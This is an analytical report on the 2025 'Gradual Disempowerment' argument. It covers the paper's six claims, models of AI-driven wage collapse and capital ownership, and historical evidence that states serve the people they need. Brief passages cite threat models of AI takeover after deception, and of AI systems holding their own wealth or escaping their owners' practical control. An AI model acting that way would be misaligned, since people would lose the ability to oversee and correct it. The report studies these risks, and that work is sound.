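# The 2025 gradual disempowerment argument and its claim that aligned AI is not enough

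## The paper, its six claims and the terms it uses

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv in January 2025. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people to function. A firm needs staff, a government needs taxpayers, and ideas need people to pass them on. In their view, if AI takes over those roles, this reason for serving people weakens, even if every AI system does what its designers intended.

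The same authors published a shorter version, *Position* (2025), that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. ICML ran a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view and do not report new results. The organisers limited these papers to eight pages and asked reviewers to judge whether each one made a compelling case that deserved wider exposure, whether or not they agreed with it. Acceptance therefore shows that reviewers thought the argument was well made and worth discussing, but it is weak evidence that the argument is correct.

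The organisers also required every position paper to describe and answer at least one serious opposing view. Two objections appear in both the plain-language summary of *Position* and the longer version. The first is that technological disruption has usually raised human welfare overall. The authors replied that societies stayed in line with human interests only because thriving economies, states and cultures still needed people to take part. The second is that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. The authors answered that people might fail because pressure on one part of society spreads to the rest: companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

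Kulveit and colleagues kept their thesis just as strong in the conference paper. In both versions, they wrote that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process and that aligning individual AI systems is not sufficient. The wording changed most clearly on bad incentives. In the longer text, AI systems follow the rewards that society already offers for harmful outcomes, much as an unscrupulous employee might. In the conference abstract, they wrote that AI may "amplify existing misalignments" by optimising the economy, culture or the state more powerfully, which gives AI a larger part in running those systems.

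The idea has since spread well beyond machine learning. On its page *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends that more people work on clarifying the issue, and notes that people disagree about how serious it is. The idea reached general news in October 2026, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### The sudden takeover it departs from

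According to Kulveit and colleagues, most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerned one of two dangers. The first is deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or new biological weapons. The second is a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, possibly after a period of deception. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists takeover accounts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's in 2008 and Nick Bostrom's in 2014 to a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

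These two dangers shaped the research. Engineers worked on keeping AI systems honest, and policy researchers worked on tests for dangerous capabilities. Gradual disempowerment could happen despite this work. It requires no sudden jump in what AI can do and no coordinated bid for power by AI systems. When a bank automates its loan decisions, a safety tester would find no fault in software that is doing its job, and there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

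Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a similar argument in 2025, proposing that smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, could accumulate until society collapsed. Institutions break down in that scenario, whereas in the future Kulveit and his co-authors describe, they may work very well, with a growing economy and an efficient state, but have less and less to do with what people want.

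### Two meanings of "alignment"

In AI safety, "alignment" usually describes a single AI system. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the narrow definition in April 2018, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property by the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition covers motives but not skill. Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best but may still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. If the assistant buys apples because they believe their employer likes apples, and the employer prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned AI could even build an unaligned one if it got the design wrong. Christiano also separated the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the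 problem of working out what the right thing is.

Kulveit and colleagues also applied the word "aligned" to institutions. A societal system is a large arrangement, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people act in and that shapes their future. It is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. This report calls that societal alignment to distinguish it from intent alignment, because one can exist without the other. Suppose a tobacco company uses an AI that tries faithfully to do what the company wants. The AI has intent alignment, but whether the public is better off depends on what tobacco companies have reason to want, and improving the AI's intent alignment doesn't change that. The most disputed question about the paper is how far AI that does as it is told would still protect people.

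### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues built their case from six claims, which in plain words run as follows.

1. Societal systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate steering by people, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both of these weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
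4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did and so make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can aggravate trouble in the others.
6. If they drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which could in the extreme leave them unable to stay alive.

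The supply of coffee illustrates these claims. A city has coffee in the morning because people want it and can pay for it, and because growers, dockers, roasters and café staff earn a living by providing it, even though nobody is in charge of making sure it arrives.

People can steer the coffee trade deliberately, which is called explicit control. Drinkers can boycott a roaster that mistreats its growers, pickers can strike, and voters can back a law on pesticides. The trade also benefits people even if nobody intends it to. It needs pickers and dockers, so somebody must pay them and leave them healthy enough to work the next day. They spend their wages on coffee and other goods, which gives other producers a reason to cater to them. Implicit alignment is this tendency of a system to serve people because it needs their labour, thought or cooperation. "Gradual Disempowerment" says the tendency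 is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If machines grow, ship, roast and pour the coffee, the wages disappear, and so does the unplanned benefit. Explicit control also weakens, which is the less obvious half of the third claim. Pickers without jobs cannot strike. People can still boycott, but only with force proportional to the share of total spending that humans control. They also keep the formal right to vote, but its force then depends on whether the state has other reasons to listen to voters.

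How bad the outcome is depends on whether disempowerment ends up relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay as well off as before, or become better off, while their share of influence shrinks. They drink better coffee, perhaps bought with dividends or a state allowance, but have little say in how the world uses its land and energy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Other buyers outbid them for land and energy, so they lose access to coffee first and then food. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity, so figures on income and living standards would not show it.

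### Which claims carry the weight

The argument depends most on the idea that systems serve people because they need them. If that idea is mostly wrong, and constitutions, moral beliefs or habit keep governments decent, then replacing workers and soldiers would remove much less protection than "Gradual Disempowerment" claims. Most of the reason to expect the predicted drift would then be gone.

Showing that human work will remain valuable answers only part of the argument, because the claim about bad incentives requires only that some harmful activity is already profitable and that AI is good at it. For example, a media company that earns money by holding people's attention can use AI to hold more of it without laying off any editors.

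The links between systems don't create misalignment by themselves, but they spread it from one system to another and block the obvious remedy. If only the economy went wrong, a state that still answered to its citizens could tax the owners of AI and support everyone else. The paper's pessimistic conclusion depends on the owners of AI influencing the state before it does this, or on the state losing its own reasons to support its citizens.

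The last claim is that people would lose most of their influence and that this would amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A reader can accept one part of this claim without the other.

The third claim is conditional, and the numbered list omits the premise needed to show that its condition will hold. Kulveit and colleagues supply that premise in their summary, where they argue that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every function, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship, and that organisations that decline to use them will lose out to those that do. The argument relies heavily on this competition, so an effective agreement among firms or among states to keep people in particular roles would weaken it, even if AI could do everything.

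### What the authors did not say

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls present-day society "fairly aligned" but does not claim that it is just. It notes that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. It argues only that people kept some minimum of influence, because even the worst regimes of the past relied on them and were liable to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. That minimum can be very low. Plantation owners depended entirely on enslaved workers and treated them atrociously. Being needed gives people some leverage, but how much they get out of it depends on what else they have, such as the freedom to leave or to organise.

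"Gradual Disempowerment" contains no measurements and does not put a number on the danger. It refers to a "substantial risk" and to outcomes that "could plausibly" follow, and it leaves estimating how disempowered people already are to future research. Its summary is in places bolder than its six claims, which are full of "if", "might" and "may". In the summary, decision-makers "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement. The paper is better judged by the more cautious version, because that is the one its reasoning supports.

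Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the paper contains only feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight, and he thinks this conflict would redirect events, possibly before the most capable AI arrives. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but the authors did consider resistance. They asked whether people would coordinate and gave reasons to doubt that it would be enough. They don't explain when resistance succeeds, however, which makes it hard to tell whether the future they describe is likely or merely possible.

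### What kind of evidence could test each claim

No society has yet run without human labour, so no one can test the whole argument directly. Researchers can test parts of it against cases where some group became less necessary, or where AI already does some of the work. These cases test some of the six claims much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
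| Systems serve people fairly well, with no guarantee | History of rights and living standards | People disagree about what counts as serving them well |
| Dependence on people helps to keep systems in line | History of armies, labour and the vote; comparisons of states that live on taxes with states that live on oil; field experiments on taxation | Wealth, war and ideas changed at the same time |
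| Less dependence leads to drift | Economic models of full automation; data on jobs and wages | Models follow from their assumptions, and the data cover only the beginning |
| AI pursues bad incentives more effectively | Experiments with AI-made content; observation of AI in use | Short experiments say little about slow cultural change |
| Trouble spreads between systems | Historical cases of wealth buying political power; models of feedback | Counter-pressures are hard to identify in advance |
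| Drift ends in disempowerment and possibly extinction | Reasoning about resources and about whether people could recover | Nobody can observe the outcome in time to use the knowledge |

Studies of people using chatbots need care as evidence here, because they record what happens to individuals while the paper is about whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, connects the two by arguing that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the assistants pull the teams' work away from the values that people working without AI would have expressed, and the teams win anyway because they are faster or more capable, important work could drift from human values while people are still doing part of it. Conversation records can help show whether assistants pull work away from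 those values, but researchers would need evidence from firms and markets to find out whether such teams win.

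## Economic models of a world that no longer needs human labour

The economic argument starts from the loop in the coffee example, where wages pay for purchases and purchases guide what firms make. Kulveit and colleagues note that US workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. People therefore do most of the economy's work and, through their spending, decide most of what it produces.

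If AI does the same work for less money, the labour share (the part of national income that people receive for work) falls, households have less to spend, and people have less influence through strikes and purchases.

The argument is weakest where it moves from wages to spending, because the 60% figure measures only income from work, while the 70% figure includes spending from any source. A retired couple living on dividends influence what shops stock just as a nurse does. Kulveit and colleagues partly allowed for this, writing that household spending power would fall "without unprecedented changes in redistribution". They wrote much less about ownership, which is another way for households to keep their spending power. Whether the loop breaks therefore depends on how far wages fall and who receives the money that no longer goes to wages.

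### Why firms would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues named four pressures that would push firms to replace staff with AI. The most familiar is competition. An insurer that lets AI settle claims can pay customers sooner and charge lower premiums than a rival that has a person handle every claim, so the rival has to do the same or lose business. The researchers expected this pressure to extend well beyond routine work. Once AI makes better decisions about investments and suppliers, a firm that insists on close human oversight of each decision could become uncompetitive.

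AI is also easier to scale than human labour. A claims assessor takes years to train and then handles one file at a time, while a firm can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computers and run it all night. Investors who want fast growth have reason to prefer firms that can expand without hiring.

The law also widens the cost gap between human workers and AI. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while *Gradual Disempowerment* said in January 2025 that AI faced few equivalent costs. New safety rules for AI would probably narrow the gap only a little, because payroll taxes and employment law would still apply only to human workers.

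The last pressure is a decline in spending on human skills. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years has good reason not to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has good reason not to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of radiologists increases the need for AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud imagined investors asking why they should fund human skills that will bring lower returns than a fully automated alternative. This decline can start early because it depends only on a belief that AI will improve. It can also reverse if the AI arrives late, since the few remaining radiologists will earn more and students will come back.

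All four pressures give a firm a reason to buy less human labour, but none gives it a reason to hand its profits to the AI.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Machines have replaced weavers, laundresses and clerks, and wages still rose. To explain why AI could be different, Kulveit and colleagues relied on a 2018 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to know what to calculate. Under what Korinek and Stiglitz called "worker-replacing technological change", machines can do the more complex work too. Each such machine is economically equivalent to an extra worker, and more competition for the same jobs lowers pay and raises returns for the owners of the land, buildings and equipment that the work requires.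 Eventually, employers will pay a person no more for a job than the cost of running a machine that does it equally well.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled what could happen to wages during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task a person can. They split all work into very small tasks and ranked them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task below some level of difficulty, and only people can do the rest. That level rises as computing improves.

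Dividing work into such small tasks answers the common objection that technology always creates new jobs, because the model treats a new job as a new combination of old tasks. Writing instructions for chatbots, for example, is a recent occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the reply and judging it, all of which people did long before chatbots. If machines can do each of these tasks, the new job doesn't create a need for human workers.

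The tasks depend on one another. A cup of coffee needs growing, shipping, roasting and pouring, and extra roasting can't make up for missing shipping. Korinek and Suh described this dependence with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is lower the harder it is for one task to stand in for another. They set it at 0.5 in their simulations. At that value, and as long as labour is scarcer than capital, their formula for output simplifies to:

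Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

Y is total output, K is the amount of capital (here, machines and equipment), L is the amount of labour, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and A is the general level of productivity. The table shows the formula's results for ten units of capital, one unit of labour and A equal to 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Labour on each human task | Capital on each machine task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
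|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 14.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | none | 11.0 (people and machines together) | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because people are the bottleneck. If machines grow, ship and roast coffee very quickly, the number of people pouring it limits how much can be served, so an extra worker is worth a lot. But the displaced pickers, dockers and roasters crowd into the tasks that remain. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, this crowding lowers wages more than higher productivity raises them, so wages fall even though output is still growing.

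Labour stops being scarce when each human task has as much labour on it as each machine task has capital. This happens when Φ/(1 − Φ) equals K/L, which in this example means when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. Only people can do the other 9%, but an extra person is worth no more than an extra machine, so wages collapse before full automation. Korinek and Suh gave a harsher example in which tasks substitute for one another very poorly. Wages in that example rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%.

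In the table, wages start and end at 1, so the collapse reverses gains that automation itself made possible. Today's workers already have some of those gains. Korinek and Suh started their simulations with machines doing 61% of tasks, and their parameters imply that full automation would cut the wage from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

The table also holds the stock of machines fixed. In practice, high returns would lead people to save and build more machines, which would make labour scarce again and push wages back up. The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. If some tasks always remain beyond the reach of machines, then on Korinek and Suh's parameters wages keep rising in the long run as long as machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. At a faster rate, wages collapse even though the human tasks never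 run out.

Their simulations cover four cases. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it, much as in the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth case, machines take over many tasks quickly and then a long tail of harder ones more slowly, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

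Kulveit and colleagues based a chart of future wages on Korinek and Suh's simulations, but they showed only a case in which machines end up doing everything. Wages collapse in that case because of the assumption that machines can eventually do every task, so the chart illustrates their argument but adds no evidence for it. Korinek and Suh's reason for the assumption is that the brain's computing power is finite.

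Other changes to the model can help or hurt workers. If production also needs a resource that nobody can make more of, such as certain minerals, labour eventually stops being scarce even under slow automation. When this fixed resource accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25. AI that speeds up research would raise the returns to everything, including work. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, would keep wages growing even when machines could do them all. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the lost output would grow over time.

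### Higher wages and a vanishing share

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reached a more favourable conclusion about pay in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He distinguished bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods and doing science, while supplementary work includes crafts, live performance and hospitality. He showed that AGI would eventually take over all bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit growth even as computing power increased. People could keep some supplementary work indefinitely, because the computing power needed to replace them would be more useful elsewhere.

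Before AGI, people and computers make each other more productive, but afterwards their contributions just add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches A × (Q + H), where A is output per unit of computing power, Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do. A person's wage equals the value of the computing their work saves. If replicating an accountant costs $30 a day in computing, the accountant earns $30 a day, however rich the economy becomes.

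The labour share is then H/(Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take a while. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Even on the low estimate, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. If replicating a person's work takes as much computing as a brain performs, computing power would have to double about sixteen times before people and machines earned equal amounts. By his most distant estimate, it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human share too small to notice.

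Restrepo also proved that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as they used to, they would produce as much as before. A competitive economy allocates work so that no such move could raise output, which means their work must already be worth at least that much where they are.

Much of the apparent contradiction with Korinek and Suh comes from different starting points. Restrepo compared the AGI economy with one that has no computers at all. Korinek and Suh also found that wages after full automation match those in an economy with no automation, but the large drop in their simulations is measured from today's wages.

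There is also a real disagreement about what people need in order to produce anything. In Restrepo's proof, the workers in the AGI-free zone need only their skills. Actual workers also need buildings, tools, land and energy, for which they would have to outbid the AGI economy. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the return on capital more than triples after full automation, so tools would become much more expensive to hire. Restrepo acknowledged that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, but replied that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but higher rents paid to landlords would not compensate a tenant who loses a wage.

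How fast wages adjust depends on what limits automation. Restrepo expects total wages to rise smoothly if computing power is scarce. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay while others earn large premiums for tasks that machines can't do yet.

Korinek and Suh's model implies that the labour share falls towards zero if growth continues after full automation, and Restrepo agrees. The economist Philip Trammell accepts this too, but only once people stop being a bottleneck. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, he notes that capital has historically taken between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries, because extra machines lose value when there are too few people to use them. If AI leaves even some important work that only people can do, demand for that work could soar and the labour share could rise. Even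 dramatic partial automation is therefore weak support for the disempowerment argument, which depends on machines becoming good enough at nearly everything.

### Who receives the income

In a simplified example, twenty households share an income of 100, of which 60 comes from work and 40 from capital. After automation, income from work falls to 5 and income from capital rises to 95. Total income stays at 100, and wages are split equally among the households.

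According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, and the US Gini coefficient of wealth is 0.75. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person owns everything. Both figures hold in a simplified version of the US with twenty households, where five own no capital, thirteen share 20% of it, and the other two share 80%.

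| Households | Income at a 60/40 split | At 5/95, same owners | At 5/95, equal ownership | At 5/95, same owners, with a 58% tax on capital income shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with no capital | 3.00 each | 0.25 each | 5.00 each | 3.00 each |
| Thirteen with some | 3.62 each | 1.71 each | 5.00 each | 3.62 each |
| Two with most | 19.00 each | 38.25 each | 5.00 each | 19.00 each |

If nothing else changes, eighteen of the twenty households lose more than half their income, including the five without capital, who lose over 90%. The top two double theirs. With equal ownership, the shift from labour to capital would not harm incomes. A 58% tax on capital income, paid out in equal amounts, would restore every household's original income exactly.

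If capital income grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's automated economy, the thirteen middle households would recover their old incomes in about five years, provided they saved at the same rate as the rich. The five households with no capital would not recover, because wages in that economy stop growing after the collapse.

The example probably overstates how well people in the middle would do. It treats all capital as equally useful to an automated economy, but housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and Trammell argues that an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to gain from automation. Company shares stand to gain much more, and 42% of Americans own none. Rich people also tend to save more and earn higher returns. Extra capital used to correct the resulting gap by lowering returns and raising wages, but this stops once machines can replace workers.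 Trammell concludes that without a heavy, worldwide tax on capital, the richest people at the time of the transition, or the thriftiest of their heirs, would end up owning nearly everything.

### If people own the machines

In every column of the table, all of the income goes to people. This is the strongest objection to the economic part of the paper. Kulveit and colleagues showed how workers could lose their income, but wrote as if people in general would lose theirs. The owner of a robot or data centre receives what it earns. Even if the law let AI systems earn wages, firms could copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The result would be extreme inequality and perhaps power concentration, in which a few people keep control and most lose it, rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

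Guive Assadi defended a hopeful version of a world that no longer needs human labour in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). In it, AI systems hold property and do nearly all the work, while people own land and companies, live on the income from them, and buy what the AI systems make.

The best-developed reply, Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), came before the paper. Millidge compared people who expect to live off AI to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry badly needed investment, so they should have been ideally placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, often without violence.

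Millidge attributes this to a change in the kind of capital that mattered, from farmland to factories and railways. Much of the growth went to new firms that needed little outside money because they could reinvest their own profits. Landowners also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they charged industrialists roughly the market rent and missed most of the gain. He expects AI to create new forms of capital that today's owners will find just as hard to recognise and price.

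Historical research supports the outline of this story. *The Breakdown of the English Society of Orders* compares individual wealth records from before and after the Industrial Revolution and finds that noble titles and surnames explain much less of who was rich afterwards, especially where industry had grown most. The cause is less clear. *Social class and the spirit of capitalism* points out that standard theories of wealth cannot explain why aristocrats, who were richer and better educated than most, failed to lead industrialisation or gain most from it, and offers an explanation based on differences in preferences. If attitudes to work and saving kept aristocrats out of industry, modern investors, who are eager to invest in new sectors, might do better than the aristocrats did.

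The aristocrats' own fate is also less alarming than the comparison suggests. According to a Macmillan history textbook, individual landowners suffered little materially. A few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the century. But as a class they lost ground to people with newer money, which was relative disempowerment in the 2025 paper's terms.

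A larger problem with the comparison is that the aristocrats lost out to other people, such as mill owners, who could keep their profits and leave them to their children. AI that belongs to somebody can't do that, which is why Trammell reaches the opposite conclusion from Millidge. He argues that new fortunes have always broken up old ones because entrepreneurs kept part of what they created, but if the entrepreneurs are machines, their owners keep it all and old fortunes last. Millidge's argument requires AI systems that hold their own wealth, either by law or because nobody can stop them. He concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build such systems, but thinks they could arise by mistake, through hostile intent or as firms gradually give their systems more autonomy.

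If such systems do exist, how quickly people lose their share depends on how much of the new wealth they miss. Millidge argues that missing even 1% compounds until the original owners hold almost nothing. That is correct in the very long run. Suppose people start out owning the whole economy, keep what they have, and capture 99% of the new wealth their holdings entitle them to each time the economy doubles. At 18% growth a year, they would still own half the economy after 138 doublings, or almost 600 years. If they captured only half of the new wealth they were entitled to, they would own less than a quarter of the economy after five doublings, or about 21 years. Millidge thinks that incumbents in past economies captured less than half.

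Most savers also have trouble buying into the fastest-growing firms. Trammell notes that AI companies have created much of their wealth in private markets, which only large investors can enter, and that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This barrier has fallen since 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, with up to 20% of the shares on offer for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Index funds, which many Americans hold through their pension plans, could soon own Anthropic shares too.

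Small investors are arriving late. Anthropic was already worth $1.5 trillion when trading began (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), so founders, staff and private investors had taken the gains up to that point. The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), about a twentieth of the company's value. The part set aside for small investors is roughly 1% of the company.

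Automation would also leave people who own capital more vulnerable than they are now. If a middle household in the example loses all its capital today, it loses 17% of its income and can save again from its wages. After automation, the same loss would take away 85% of its income and leave it an income of only 0.25 from which to rebuild. Fraud, a bad investment or a government that seizes property would do lasting damage. In *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, Duvenaud discussed how property rights themselves could erode. Equal ownership wouldn't remove the danger, because all twenty households would then depend on capital for 95% of their income.

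These replies only partly answer the objection. They give good reasons to expect that most people would own little and that their ownership would be insecure. To conclude that *all* people would lose their economic influence, Kulveit and colleagues must also show that AI systems would keep wealth for themselves or that owners would lose control of what they own.

### Ownership without control

The formal models can't show whether owners would keep control. Korinek and Suh's model, for example, assumes that people control the economy. It has a single household that represents everyone, supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, the household gains as an owner whatever it loses as a worker. It also decides how much of the economy's output to consume and how much to invest.

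In practice, owners leave managers to run their companies. A saver with an index fund owns a tiny share of hundreds of companies, and has little reason to study any of them and almost no say in how they operate. Millidge argues that shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses by managers, who know the business better and care about it more. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow, so he thinks people could lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership. How serious this is depends on whether the AI systems faithfully pursue what the owners want, a question the income models leave aside.

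The tax in the last column of the table leaves every household with exactly the income it had before, but the five households without capital now receive 2.75 of their 3.00 only as long as a government keeps collecting the tax. They used to earn all of it by doing work that somebody needed and that they could refuse to do. Restrepo's title refers to this loss of importance. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that after AGI nobody would miss them.

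Economic growth also would not show whether people were still in charge. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, consumption falls from about 78% of output at the start to 44% in the fully automated economy, because the household puts the rest into building more machines. This benefits the household, since the machines allow more consumption later. Kulveit and colleagues described an economy that looks much the same from outside, with most activity going into vast computing infrastructure, but for purposes that mean nothing to people. In both cases, national accounts would record the spending as investment and GDP would rise.

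## Soldiers, workers and officials: the historical case that states serve the people they need

If wages collapse, most households will depend on a government willing to tax the owners of machines on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would stay willing once they no longer needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. They argue that states built schools and widened the vote largely because of this need. Duvenaud put it more bluntly to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

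### War, resistance and bargaining

The best-known version of this idea comes from the sociologist and historian Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) Kulveit and colleagues cite. Tilly wanted to explain how Europe went from several hundred small powers in 1500 to about 25 states by 1900.

His mechanism starts with a ruler who wants to win a war and needs men, weapons, food and money. Other people have most of these, so the ruler sends officials to take them. Villagers hide their grain, dodge the recruiters and sometimes riot. Crushing every riot costs money and ties up troops, so the ruler bargains, perhaps by letting an assembly approve taxes or by opening courts to complaints. Many of the officials and some of the concessions remain after the war. The state enters the next war larger and able to demand more, and the bargaining resumes.

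Ordinary people can bargain with a state only if it deals with them directly. In *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), Tilly describes how the French crown before 1789 ruled mostly through nobles, guilds, town governments and financiers who bought the right to collect taxes. The Revolution replaced them with a hierarchy of officials running from the national legislature down to each village. Citizenship grew out of this direct contact, as a set of mutual obligations between the state and whole categories of people.

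In 1792, the French revolutionary government gave the vote to wage-earners without property, though not to servants or vagabonds, largely on the ground that men who might have to fight should help choose the government they would be fighting for. In March 1793, it called for a large levy of troops, and much of the country resisted. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd shouted that the regime's supporters should be killed because the regime was exposing citizens to death. Between about 1798 and 1805, almost every district south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon reported at least 30% of its conscripts missing.

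France also shows that the exchange can easily break down. The constitution of 1795 brought back a tax qualification for voting while the country was still at war, although it exempted men who had fought for the Republic. After 1815, the restored monarchy let only about 100,000 men vote. Broad male suffrage returned in 1848, after another revolution, but French governments had raised armies without it for the half century before.

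Other scholars doubt that war drives the process. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* presents an analysis in which leaders extract as much as they can whatever the level of foreign competition, because they always face rivals at home. A historian writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argued that others had damaged Tilly's thesis by turning an account of European history into a universal rule, and had neglected the resistance and bargaining in it. The first criticism doesn't defeat the disempowerment argument, because a ruler's reason for wanting resources doesn't matter as long as people can withhold them. The second is more serious, because without resistance and bargaining a ruler's need leads only to extraction.

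### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

The number of soldiers a state needs depends heavily on technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies had to bring their food and ammunition by cart or live off the surrounding farmland, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways removed this limit, and states could then put a tenth of their population in uniform. To find that many soldiers, they had to recruit from most of society.

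The researchers looked for changes in army size after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution supposedly created the "nation in arms"; 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war; and 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. Army sizes rose sharply after 1859 and fell after 1970, but did not change significantly after 1789. In their analysis, the length of each country's railway track and whether it had cruise missiles explained much of the rise and fall.

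The railway result is firmer than the missile result. Governments rarely built extra track because they expected a war, so a long network was not just a sign of military ambition. Onorato and his co-authors had no similar assurance for missiles, but they kept both conclusions in the published version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014).

This supports one premise of the disempowerment argument, that new technology can reduce a state's need for people as well as increase it. It doesn't show that people gained anything from serving. Two of the researchers, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, tested that separately in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012). Using data on nineteen countries from 1816 to 2000, they compared changes in top inheritance tax rates in countries that mobilised for mass war with changes over the same years in countries that did not. Mass mobilisation led to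 much higher taxes on large fortunes, but extending the vote made little difference. Income taxes also rose. In the United States, the top rate went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

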